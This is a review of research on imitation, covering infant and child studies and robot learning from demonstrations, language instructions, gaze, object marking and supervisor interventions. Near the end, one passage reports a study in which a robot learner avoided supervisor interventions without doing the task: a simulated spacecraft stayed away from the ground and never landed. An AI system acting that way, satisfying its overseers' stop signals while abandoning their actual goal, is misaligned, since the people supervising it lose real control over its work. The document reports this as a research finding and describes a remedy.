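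Three later studies tested this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, varied how distracting the scene was. Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, varied whether the adult addressed the infant. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested infants in a laboratory, at home and at day care. The table shows how many infants copied the head touch.

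| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original study (2002) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Same study, blanket already familiar | – | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Same study, red smileys on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) | – |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
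| Same study, adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

Beisert and colleagues think infants pay less attention to an adult's head when she is wrapped in a blanket because the blanket looks so odd. When she had already worn it while playing with them for several minutes, they copied her as often as they copied an adult with free hands. This is hard to reconcile with rational imitation, because her hands were still occupied. The test with smileys was less conclusive, since its result did not differ significantly from either original condition.

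Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation, that infants copy movements that match their own. Infants lean on their hands when they bend towards the lamp, and the adult did the same only when her hands were free. But this doesn't explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012), Buttelmann and Zmyj also argue that Paulus's own results have other explanations.

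Király and colleagues now favour *natural pedagogy*, the theory that eye contact and hearing their name lead infants to expect a lesson. When the adult ignored them, infants watched for about as long, but were no more likely to copy her when her hands were free than when they were occupied. This counts against the distraction account, since the blanket was just as odd as when she engaged with them. But natural pedagogy doesn't explain the result with the familiar blanket.

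Heimann and colleagues found no difference between the conditions. Their experimenters neither shivered nor mentioned the cold, so the infants may not have realised why the adult was holding a blanket. Whether infants weigh an adult's constraints is therefore unsettled, although many do copy an action they don't need.

Infants also copy actions in a fairly abstract form. In Király and colleagues' first experiment, all the infants tried using their hands first. Of the 28 who then used their heads, only three began with the forehead, while others used the mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned close. They seem to have learned "touch the lamp with your head" rather than the adult's exact movement. In a second experiment, when an adult stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only one infant in 14 copied her.

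### Working out which steps play the music

Older children can learn from variation across demonstrations. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, give the example of someone making peanut butter sandwiches who always turns the jar lid anticlockwise but only sometimes wipes their hands first. An observer can conclude that the wiping is unnecessary.

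To test whether children reason this way, an experimenter showed a musical toy to 81 children between 41 and 70 months old. She said she didn't know how it worked, then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, twice each. Each of the three conditions had 27 children. In the sequences below, each letter stands for one action.

| Condition | Music | No music |
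|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC, ABC, ABC | DEC, EDC |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | – |

The children then tried to make the toy play. The experimenters controlled it remotely and made it play the first time each child performed C. The analysis used only what the child did up to that point.

| What the child performed | ABC condition | BC condition | C condition |
|---|---|---|---|
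| Whole successful sequence | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Only BC | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Only C | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Something else | 4 | 10 | 11 |

Some children worked out the shorter sequence when the evidence supported it, even though nobody had shown them BC or C alone. A program that kept only the actions common to every success would have chosen ABC, BC and C in the three conditions, respectively. Most children were more cautious. In the BC condition, for instance, another action always came before BC, so the toy might have needed three actions even if the first could vary.

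Buchsbaum and colleagues' model uses Bayes' rule to combine these considerations. Suppose a child has seen only two sequences, ABC and DBC, and both played music. The candidate causes are the whole sequences and their possible endings: ABC, DBC, BC and C. A hypothesis is a set of candidates, any one of which is enough to start the music.

Before seeing the results, the child considers some hypotheses more likely than others. A candidate with n actions belongs to the set with probability

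1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−β(n − 2))).

A low p means the child expects few ways to start the music. A high β means the child expects adults not to waste actions, which favours longer sequences. The values that best fit the children's choices were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These give a probability of 31% for a sequence of three actions, 10% for two and 3% for one. The probability of the whole hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of including each member of the set and leaving out every other candidate.

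The model then discards every hypothesis that conflicts with the results, such as "only ABC works", because DBC also played music. The sets that remain contain BC, C, or both ABC and DBC. The model rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, which gives 41% to the set of ABC and DBC and 22% to BC alone, with the rest spread over other combinations.

Finally, the simulated child picks a hypothesis according to its probability and performs one of its sequences at random. This gives a 34% chance of BC, 28% each for ABC and DBC, and 9% for C. BC is the most likely choice even though the most probable single hypothesis is that the two whole sequences, ABC and DBC, work, because a child who picks that hypothesis performs only one of them.

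If DBC had failed, that failure would have ruled out BC and C as well, and the simulated child would always perform ABC. One failure can therefore be more informative than another success, and a robot that learns only from successful demonstrations misses that information.

In the BC condition, whole sequences and BC are about equally likely under the model, and the children chose whole sequences 10 times and BC 7 times. In the ABC condition, the model's probabilities are 78% and 22%, but the children's choices were more lopsided, at 20 to 1. The overall correlation between the model and the children's choices was 0.93, partly because Buchsbaum and colleagues chose p and β to fit these data.

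### When the demonstrator is a teacher

A second experiment tested the model without changing those values. Another 27 children, aged 44 to 62 months, saw the sequences from the BC condition. This time, the experimenter said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. Fourteen children copied a whole successful sequence, 13 did something else, and none performed only BC.

The children had a good reason to change their answer. If BC had been enough, a helpful teacher could simply have performed BC. The model expresses this by adding a term for how the demonstrator chooses what to do:

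p(h | a, e) ∝ p(e | a, h) × p(a | h) × p(h),

where h is a hypothesis, a is the demonstrated actions and e is the effect. If the demonstrator chooses at random, p(a | h) is the same for every sequence and makes no difference. If she is a teacher, it is proportional to how strongly the demonstration would lead a learner to believe h.

Suppose a child thinks the toy is equally likely to need only BC or all of ABC, and the teacher performs one sequence that works. The teacher has to perform ABC if the toy needs it, but can perform either sequence if BC is enough. In that second case, seeing BC would make an ordinary learner certain that BC is enough, while seeing ABC would leave the learner only 50% sure, so the teacher performs BC two-thirds of the time and ABC one-third. A child who sees ABC should therefore be 75% sure that the toy needs all three actions.

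A teacher who expects the child to reason this way is even less likely to perform ABC when BC is enough. Repeating the calculation raises the child's confidence to 83%, then to 88%, and eventually to near certainty.

The correlation between the model and the children's choices in this experiment was 0.99. This is better evidence than the first fit, but the comparison group came from the earlier experiment, so children were not randomly assigned to have a teacher. The main change was that nobody performed BC alone, since the number who copied a whole sequence rose only from 10 to 14. Because each child gave only one response, the results don't show whether individual children weigh probabilities or only the group as a whole appears to.

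A robot that measured importance by consistency would have learned something different from the teacher than the children did. She changed the first action from one success to the next, which would normally suggest that it was unimportant. But the children paid attention to the number of actions, which was always three.

### Copying steps that visibly do nothing

Children also copy steps that they can see are useless, which psychologists call *overimitation*. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005), a person used a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box and included some unnecessary actions. Young chimpanzees and children aged three and four often copied everything when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the unnecessary actions, but the children still copied them.

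One explanation for why children copy irrelevant actions is that they misunderstand how the object works. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, first trained children aged three to five to spot irrelevant actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before opening it. The children still copied irrelevant actions on new objects, even when an adult told them to copy only what was necessary. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children see an adult's deliberate actions as causes and can't easily stop doing so. However, Király and colleagues note in their review of the study that four-year-olds did not copy an irrelevant action if it broke the rule that a cause has to touch the thing it affects.

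Other explanations are social. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe theories in which children copy to bond with the adult, or because they think everyone should do the activity this way. Király and colleagues cite a study in which preschoolers copied actions that they had already discovered were unnecessary. In another study, four-year-olds saw one adult use extra steps and another leave them out. The children copied the extra steps less often when the efficient adult handed them the object. A mistaken belief about causes doesn't easily explain why it mattered who handed them the object, although the children did not drop the extra steps completely.

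The social explanations matter for robots because a step can be intentional without helping achieve a physical result. Király and colleagues give the example of cutlery, which makes eating harder for a child but is part of eating properly. A robot that treated every physically unnecessary step as incidental would learn to leave out the cutlery.

### Showing and doing

Teachers also act differently when they are teaching a task than when they are just performing it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models this difference. Someone doing a task chooses actions that achieve the goal, while someone showing it also considers what an observer would conclude and chooses actions that make the goal easier to recognise.

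Suppose a person can carry a mug past a laptop along one of three paths. Each path takes some effort, and for a person who cares about the laptop, going near it adds a penalty. The table shows the choices of a noisily rational person who is only doing the task, and what an observer should conclude if they began with no idea whether the person cared.

| Path | Effort | Laptop penalty | Chosen if they care | Chosen if they don't | Observer's belief that they care |
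|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 3 | 21% | 71% | 23% |
| Slight curve | 1 | 1 | 58% | 26% | 69% |
| Wide curve | 3 | 0 | 21% | 4% | 86% |

A person who cares about the laptop usually takes the slight curve when doing the task, but to show that they care, they should take the wide one. The wide curve takes more effort than the extra distance is worth, but it is informative because someone who didn't care would hardly ever choose it.

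In two experiments, Ho and colleagues found that when people were teaching, they changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. They also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes people are only doing the task, learned better from the teaching demonstrations. The mug example gives the same result. An observer who watches the person doing the task assigns the truth an average probability of 63%. If the person always picks the most informative path, the average rises to 86% when they care about the laptop and 77% when they don't.

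Such a learner can still misjudge how strong the preference is. If it assumes the wide curve was the best path for the person, it will conclude that avoiding the last point of the laptop penalty was worth two extra points of effort, and so estimate that the person minds being near the laptop at least twice as much as they do. A robot with this estimate would keep taking long detours after the lesson.

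Deliberate variation can cause a similar mistake. The expert teachers in Lausanne varied whatever the task left free, to show the robot what didn't matter. A program that infers costs and noise together might attribute a teacher's deliberate changes in the mug's height to an unsteady hand. If it also assumed the hand was equally unsteady in every direction, it would overestimate how hard the teacher was working to keep a constant distance from the laptop.

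Ho, Cushman and colleagues later pointed out that pauses and repetitions can also carry meaning if the observer knows the actor is trying to communicate. A teacher might pause for a second before passing the laptop to draw attention to it. In a model of ordinary performance, the same pause could look like hesitation or a preference for moving slowly.

### Mistaking a performance for a lesson

A learner can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that someone is teaching when they aren't. Suppose it expects the person with the mug to always choose the most informative path. If the person goes straight past the laptop, the learner will be certain that the person doesn't care about the laptop, because a teacher who cared would have taken the wide curve. But someone who cares and is only delivering coffee goes straight 21% of the time.

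Overimitation may partly result from children mistakenly thinking that an adult is teaching them. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that earlier experiments did not make clear whether the adult was teaching. The adults may have looked or pointed in ways that suggested they were, which would have given the children a reason to copy every step. Those experiments did not test this directly, so it remains a possible explanation.

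Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that teaching helps children learn the intended material quickly but narrows the range of hypotheses they consider. A child who wrongly assumes that an adult is teaching could therefore stop exploring a toy too early, even though the adult never meant to show everything the toy can do.

Infants seem more likely to treat an action as a lesson when the adult addresses them. When the adult had free hands, 65% copied the head touch if she addressed them, compared with 29% if she ignored them. But knowing that someone is teaching isn't enough to tell which actions are part of the lesson. In Breazeal and Scassellati's example, a man showing a robot how to open a jar stops to check that the robot is watching, but he also wipes his brow. If the robot assumed that he intended every movement as instruction, it would learn the brow wipe as a step in opening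 the jar.

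## Adding language, gaze and interventions to demonstrations

The man opening the jar could have told the robot to copy the twisting and ignore the rest. A few words can settle questions that many demonstrations leave open, such as whether someone is avoiding a laptop or staying near a colleague. Some roboticists therefore record the movement along with what people say, where they look, which objects they mark, and when they take over from a robot that is making a mistake.

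### Turning an instruction into a mask

Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, uses an instruction to limit what a learned reward can depend on. In their mug-carrying task, 19 numbers describe the scene at each moment: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three for the person's position, three for the laptop's position, and one for the height of the table.

A language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It produces a *mask*, which marks each number with a 1 if that number matters for the instruction and a 0 if it doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has 1s for the positions of the hand and the laptop and 0s for the other 13 numbers.

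A neural network then learns a reward from the demonstrations and their instructions, using the noisily rational model. Hwang and colleagues add a second term to its training, the *masking loss*:

Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|.

Here s stands for the 19 numbers, r(s) is the reward, and mⱼ is the mask's entry for number j. The sum covers every number at every recorded moment. If a number is relevant, 1 − mⱼ is zero and the term disappears. If the number is irrelevant, the program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to it and penalises the network for any change in the reward. A multiplier, λ, sets the weight of this penalty relative to explaining the demonstrations.

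The penalty can break the tie between the laptop and the colleague in the example with three lanes. Suppose the person also says "stay away from the laptop", and the mask marks the colleague's position as irrelevant. When the program shifts that position by 15 centimetres towards the laptop, the reward for avoiding the laptop stays the same, but the reward for staying near the colleague changes by half a point. The penalty applies only to the second reward, so the network learns to avoid the laptop.

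### Why a penalty tolerates mistakes

A simpler way to use a mask is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero. But if the language model wrongly marks the laptop's position as irrelevant, the network never receives that position, and more demonstrations can't help.

Strong evidence can outweigh a penalty. If the reward is a weighted sum, the masking loss for each number is proportional to the size of its weight, w. In an invented example, a weight of 1 on the laptop fits the demonstrations best, and a weight of w adds (w − 1)² to the loss. If the mask wrongly adds a penalty of 0.4|w|, the total loss is lowest at w = 0.8, so the robot still avoids the laptop almost as strongly as it should.

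If a few demonstrations happen to suggest a weight of 0.1 on the height of the table, (w − 0.1)² + 0.4|w| is lowest at w = 0, so the penalty removes that weight. The method depends on choosing a sensible λ, because a large enough penalty would also remove the weight on the laptop.

Hwang and colleagues tested how often the learned reward picked the better of two trips. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that gives the network the instruction but no mask, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match it. Deleting the numbers required up to 33% more data than penalising them. Deletion did especially badly when the masks came from the language model and there were many demonstrations, as one would expect if the network could not use the extra evidence.

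These tests favored language, however, because the simulated instructions came directly from the true preferences and so always named the right properties, whereas real people are often vaguer.

### Clarifying vague instructions

If someone just says "Stay away", the robot has to work out what to stay away from. Hwang and colleagues give the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points to a second language model, GPT-5, and ask it to explain how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the mug's path curves around the laptop, the model should return "Stay away from the laptop".

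This resembles inverse optimal control. The shortest path is roughly what a person would take if they cared only about effort, so a detour suggests that they also cared about something else. Unlike the variability hypothesis, this reasoning needs only one demonstration. But if the shortest path already avoids the laptop, there is no detour from which to infer that the person cared about avoiding it.

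The test used instructions that left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). The clarified instruction was right 76% of the time. Guessing would be right about a third of the time for the object and half the time for the relation, so the demonstrations helped. Clarification also changed the quality of the masks.

| Instruction | Numbers kept that were relevant | Relevant numbers kept |
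|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

After clarification, the masks kept fewer irrelevant numbers but also lost slightly more relevant ones. A penalty can partly make up for that loss, unlike deletion.

### Editing the list of features

Masked IRL chooses from a predefined list of numbers. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that can change that list. A person watches the robot and corrects it in words, and GPT-4o revises the robot's features in three steps, called ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK.

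In one example, a robot crosses a simulated kitchen with a stove, a kettle and a fridge. Its only features are its distances from the goal and the fridge. It passes too close to the stove, and the person says, "Don't burn yourself on the stove."

In the ADD step, the language model checks whether the existing features can explain the correction. They can't, so it proposes the distance from the stove as a new feature and writes a short program to calculate it. GENERALIZE then identifies the purpose of the correction, which is to avoid burns. The simulation lists both the stove and the kettle as heat sources, so the new feature becomes the distance from heat sources. Finally, MASK checks each feature separately and removes the distance from the fridge.

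Demonstrations then determine the weights. Words tell the robot which features matter, and movements show how much they matter relative to one another.

The researchers tested every combination of the three edits in simple simulated worlds. A score of 1 means the robot took the best possible route, and 0 means it took the worst. They compared FLEX with a method that only adds features, one that only removes them from a long starting list, and one that prompts the language model once for a complete new list.

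| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds | Only removes | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The single request used the same language model as FLEX, so much of the difference must come from dividing the job into steps. In separate tests, the ADD step still made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would produce at least one wrong edit. The scores were high anyway, so probably either many of these edits do little harm or a later step undoes them.

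A robot at home would be corrected many times, so the researchers also tested sequences of five corrections. A simulated arm carried coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, or a bowling ball past fragile objects. In the coffee task, the person first told the robot to go near a bowl that turned out not to matter, and later told it to ignore the bowl.

In the fourth stage, a phone lies right beside the laptop. A robot that avoids only the laptop also stays clear of the phone, so its behaviour looks correct until someone takes the laptop away. The laptop and lamp that always share a tray pose the same problem. FLEX learned the intended preference after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

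Twelve people then typed their own corrections for FLEX and for the methods that only add or only remove features. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding method for performance, understanding what they wanted, and leaving other behaviour alone. Against the removing method, only the difference in understanding was significant. The participants watched a simulated arm. FLEX also learned the right preferences when the researchers combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

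The researchers showed participants the desired movement instead of letting them choose their own preferences. Most people share the preferences used, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's common sense can fail when a preference is personal or counterintuitive.

Suppose someone says "Stay away from my phone" because the phone is recording a meeting and the robot's motors are loud. Given that the robot is carrying coffee, the language model may infer that the person wants to protect electronics. The robot would then make needless detours around the laptop. Demonstrations might not correct this, because FLEX would have replaced the phone with a single feature for all electronics, and one weight on that feature can't keep the robot far from the phone while letting it pass close to the laptop.

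FLEX also does not use what a correction implies about the weights. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" refers to a feature the robot already has, so "even further" has no effect.

### Recording where people look

People tend to look at what they need for their next action, even if they couldn't say what they need. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker to record where people looked during 1,160 minutes of playing 15 Atari video games and 71 minutes of driving a simulated car.

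For every image, their program makes a *gaze mask*, which is bright where the person looked and dark elsewhere. It adds up blurred spots from the present image and its neighbours:

mask for image i = Σⱼ α^|j| × (spot where the person looked in image i + j).

In the games, α was 0.7, so a glance three images earlier or later counted about a third as much as one at the current image. Earlier glances count because people remember what they have just seen, and later ones count because people often look at an object just before it matters.

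A network then learns to predict the person's actions by behaviour cloning, with an extra penalty if the areas of the image that activate it most strongly differ from the gaze mask. The network can still use something the person never looked at if this improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, it doesn't need the eye tracker.

On average, this raised game scores by 13% over ordinary behaviour cloning, and by 27% when the previous action appeared on the screen, the trap that de Haan and colleagues had devised. The best of the other methods that used gaze as a training penalty improved scores by 5% and 13% respectively. The 179% figure in the paper's summary compares the size of the improvement with that of the next best method, so it doesn't mean that scores nearly tripled.

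OREO, a method that randomly hides objects during training and uses no gaze data, also improved scores by 13% in the ordinary games. Adding the gaze penalty to OREO raised the improvement to 22%, so the two seem to help in different ways. In the driving simulator, gaze improved the driving score by a little over 8% on both familiar and new routes.

The method assumes that people don't look at irrelevant things. But someone carrying coffee may look at the colleague they are talking to, and avoid the edge of the table without looking directly at it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded recordings of people who were distracted or performed poorly, so their results come from unusually attentive demonstrators.

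Gaze also shows where a demonstrator is looking but not which feature they are attending to. Someone who glances at the mug could be checking its tilt or how full it is. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also acknowledge that gaze doesn't prevent a network from working out the previous action by comparing successive images.

Gaze might also help distinguish indifference from the inattention that Merker and colleagues describe. If the person looked at the laptop on every trip and still let their distance from it vary, indifference is more likely. If they never looked at it, the robot has a good reason to ask.

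### Marking and naming objects

Demonstrators can also point out relevant objects on purpose. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) had people attach small cubes to the objects that mattered and describe what they were doing as they guided a robot. A camera measured the cubes' position and orientation from patterns printed on them. Software transcribed comments such as "pick up the cup" and found the named objects in the images.

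The program blacks out everything in the images except the objects the person named or marked. One network learns to predict the person's actions from what is left, and some of its internal values must match the positions of the cubes. A second network then learns to produce the same internal values from the complete images, so the robot can later work without cubes or comments. The program also paints over the cubes in the images because they won't be there later.

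In one simulated task, the demonstrations showed a robot picking up a red block from the left or right of a table, but never from the middle. After 120 demonstrations, the robot nearly always succeeded in the middle too, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Some of this advantage probably came from extra images of randomly arranged scenes, which gave the block's position without showing it being picked up. These images are easy to collect, but they make it harder to tell how much the marking itself helped.

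Blacking out part of an image deletes information, so it has the same weakness as deleting numbers in Masked IRL. Someone who says "pick up the cup" may not think to mention the laptop they always steer around, and the laptop would then be missing from the first network's input. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one.

People may also respond to things without knowing it, like Kobayashi and Nozaki's participants, who couldn't have told a robot about the tilt they were correcting. Leaving it out would have helped, because the tilt didn't matter. But someone good at carrying full mugs may be just as unable to describe how they keep the coffee from spilling.

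### When a supervisor does nothing

A person supervising a robot provides evidence both when they take over and when they don't. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) built an early method on this idea in *Learning from Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor leaves the robot alone while it is doing well enough, takes over when it isn't, and hands back control once the problem is corrected.

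The program learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. It turns each recording into three kinds of requirement:

Q(s, a) ≤ B while the supervisor leaves the robot alone

Q(s, a) > B shortly before the supervisor takes over

Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) when the supervisor is in control and chooses a over any other action a′.

B is the threshold for "good enough". The program looks for costs that violate these requirements as little as possible, and the robot then takes the action with the lowest cost.

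Spencer and colleagues tested this on a model car that had to turn a corner without hitting anything. Behaviour cloning still failed after 1,680 steps of human driving. The new method succeeded after 1,120 steps, of which the person drove 311. A method that learned only from the takeovers needed 560 steps, 223 of them with the person driving, but its steering was about 60% jerkier. Most of the examples it learned from were emergency recoveries, whereas the new method also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene.

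When a supervisor leaves a robot alone, or a person leaves a deviation in their own movement uncorrected, an observer can infer that the present state is acceptable, or at least not worth the effort of changing. But someone who cares slightly about a deviation in their own movement can correct a little of it, while a supervisor mostly just decides whether to take over. They may prefer the mug to pass 40 centimetres from the laptop rather than 30, but if neither distance is worth taking over for, the robot can't infer that preference from their inaction.

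Supervision has one advantage over watching demonstrations. A skilled demonstrator may never let the mug get near the laptop, so the recordings don't show what they would do if it did. A clumsy robot will soon move the mug near the laptop, and the supervisor's response can then be recorded.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the effort of taking over explicitly. The probability that the supervisor intervenes is

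Φ(value of the supervisor's action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the cost of intervening. Suppose the supervisor's action is better by 2 points. If c is 1, they intervene with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the controls are across the room and c is 3, the probability falls to 16%, although they care just as much. The cost c plays the same role as the weight on effort in models of movement. Korkmaz and Bıyık choose it by hand, so a robot with the wrong value would misjudge how satisfied a quiet supervisor is.

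The supervisor also has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the formula uses the action they expect. Someone who trusts the robot too much may do nothing just before it makes a mistake. The method trains a separate network to represent these expectations but assumes they are accurate.

The method reached an 80% success rate on a real robot arm that had to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, after four rounds of three supervised attempts. In a study with 10 people, it was also better than an ordinary neural network at predicting when they would intervene. Peng, Liu and Zhou have since used interventions and demonstrations to train mobile robots in real time, without a reward function or any earlier training (*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, 2025).

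A robot can avoid interventions without doing what the supervisor wants. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated spacecraft that the supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid being stopped kept the spacecraft away from the ground and never landed it.

The absence of interventions reveals more when the supervisor is stricter. If the supervisor steps in at every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids interventions, whereas a huge number of policies avoid them if the supervisor objects to only one action in one situation. Pronovost and colleagues show that a learner whose only goal is to avoid interventions in effect gives all of these policies a reward of zero, so the reward doesn't favor the useful ones.

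Their solution is to start from a policy that already knows something about the task, for instance from demonstrations, and to minimise

rate of interventions + ω × difference from the starting policy.

When ω is small, the robot prioritizes avoiding interventions and otherwise stays as close as possible to what it had already learned. The spacecraft landed with this method. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the best policy by this measure never causes more interventions than the starting policy.

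### Effort compared with more demonstrations

Extra signals take time that people could spend on more demonstrations. Dai and colleagues tested this trade-off by giving 10 people five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. The participants gave about 11 demonstrations without markers and comments and about 9 with them. Attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds.

The researchers then trained robots on seven minutes of each kind of data, which came to 15 ordinary demonstrations or 13 with markers and comments. The success rate was about 40% with the ordinary demonstrations and over 77% with the markers and comments. This is a large benefit for the time it would take to record two more demonstrations, although the study covered only one task and eight of the participants had used robots before.

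An instruction takes only a few seconds to say, while an ordinary demonstration took about 27 seconds in Dai and colleagues' study. The largest saving for Masked IRL suggests that a robot could learn a preference from 5 demonstrations with instructions instead of about 23 without, which would save the person roughly eight minutes. This estimate excludes the engineers' work of describing the 19 numbers to the language model or, for FLEX, listing the properties of every object.

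Recording gaze adds no time to a demonstration, but it requires an eye tracker and a person who keeps looking at the screen. In two of the games, Banayeeanzade and colleagues got reasonable results with only 20% of the gaze data, so a laboratory could add a few demonstrations with gaze to a larger set recorded without it.

Interventions reduce how much people have to do, but not how long they have to pay attention. The supervisor of the model car drove for only 28% of the steps but had to watch all of them. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues found that supervisors could be too strict, doing more of the driving and keeping the car from making mistakes it could learn from, or too lenient, correcting too little. It is fairly easy to experiment with this balance on a model car, but being lenient with a robot carrying a mug of coffee means letting it get close enough to the laptop to need stopping.
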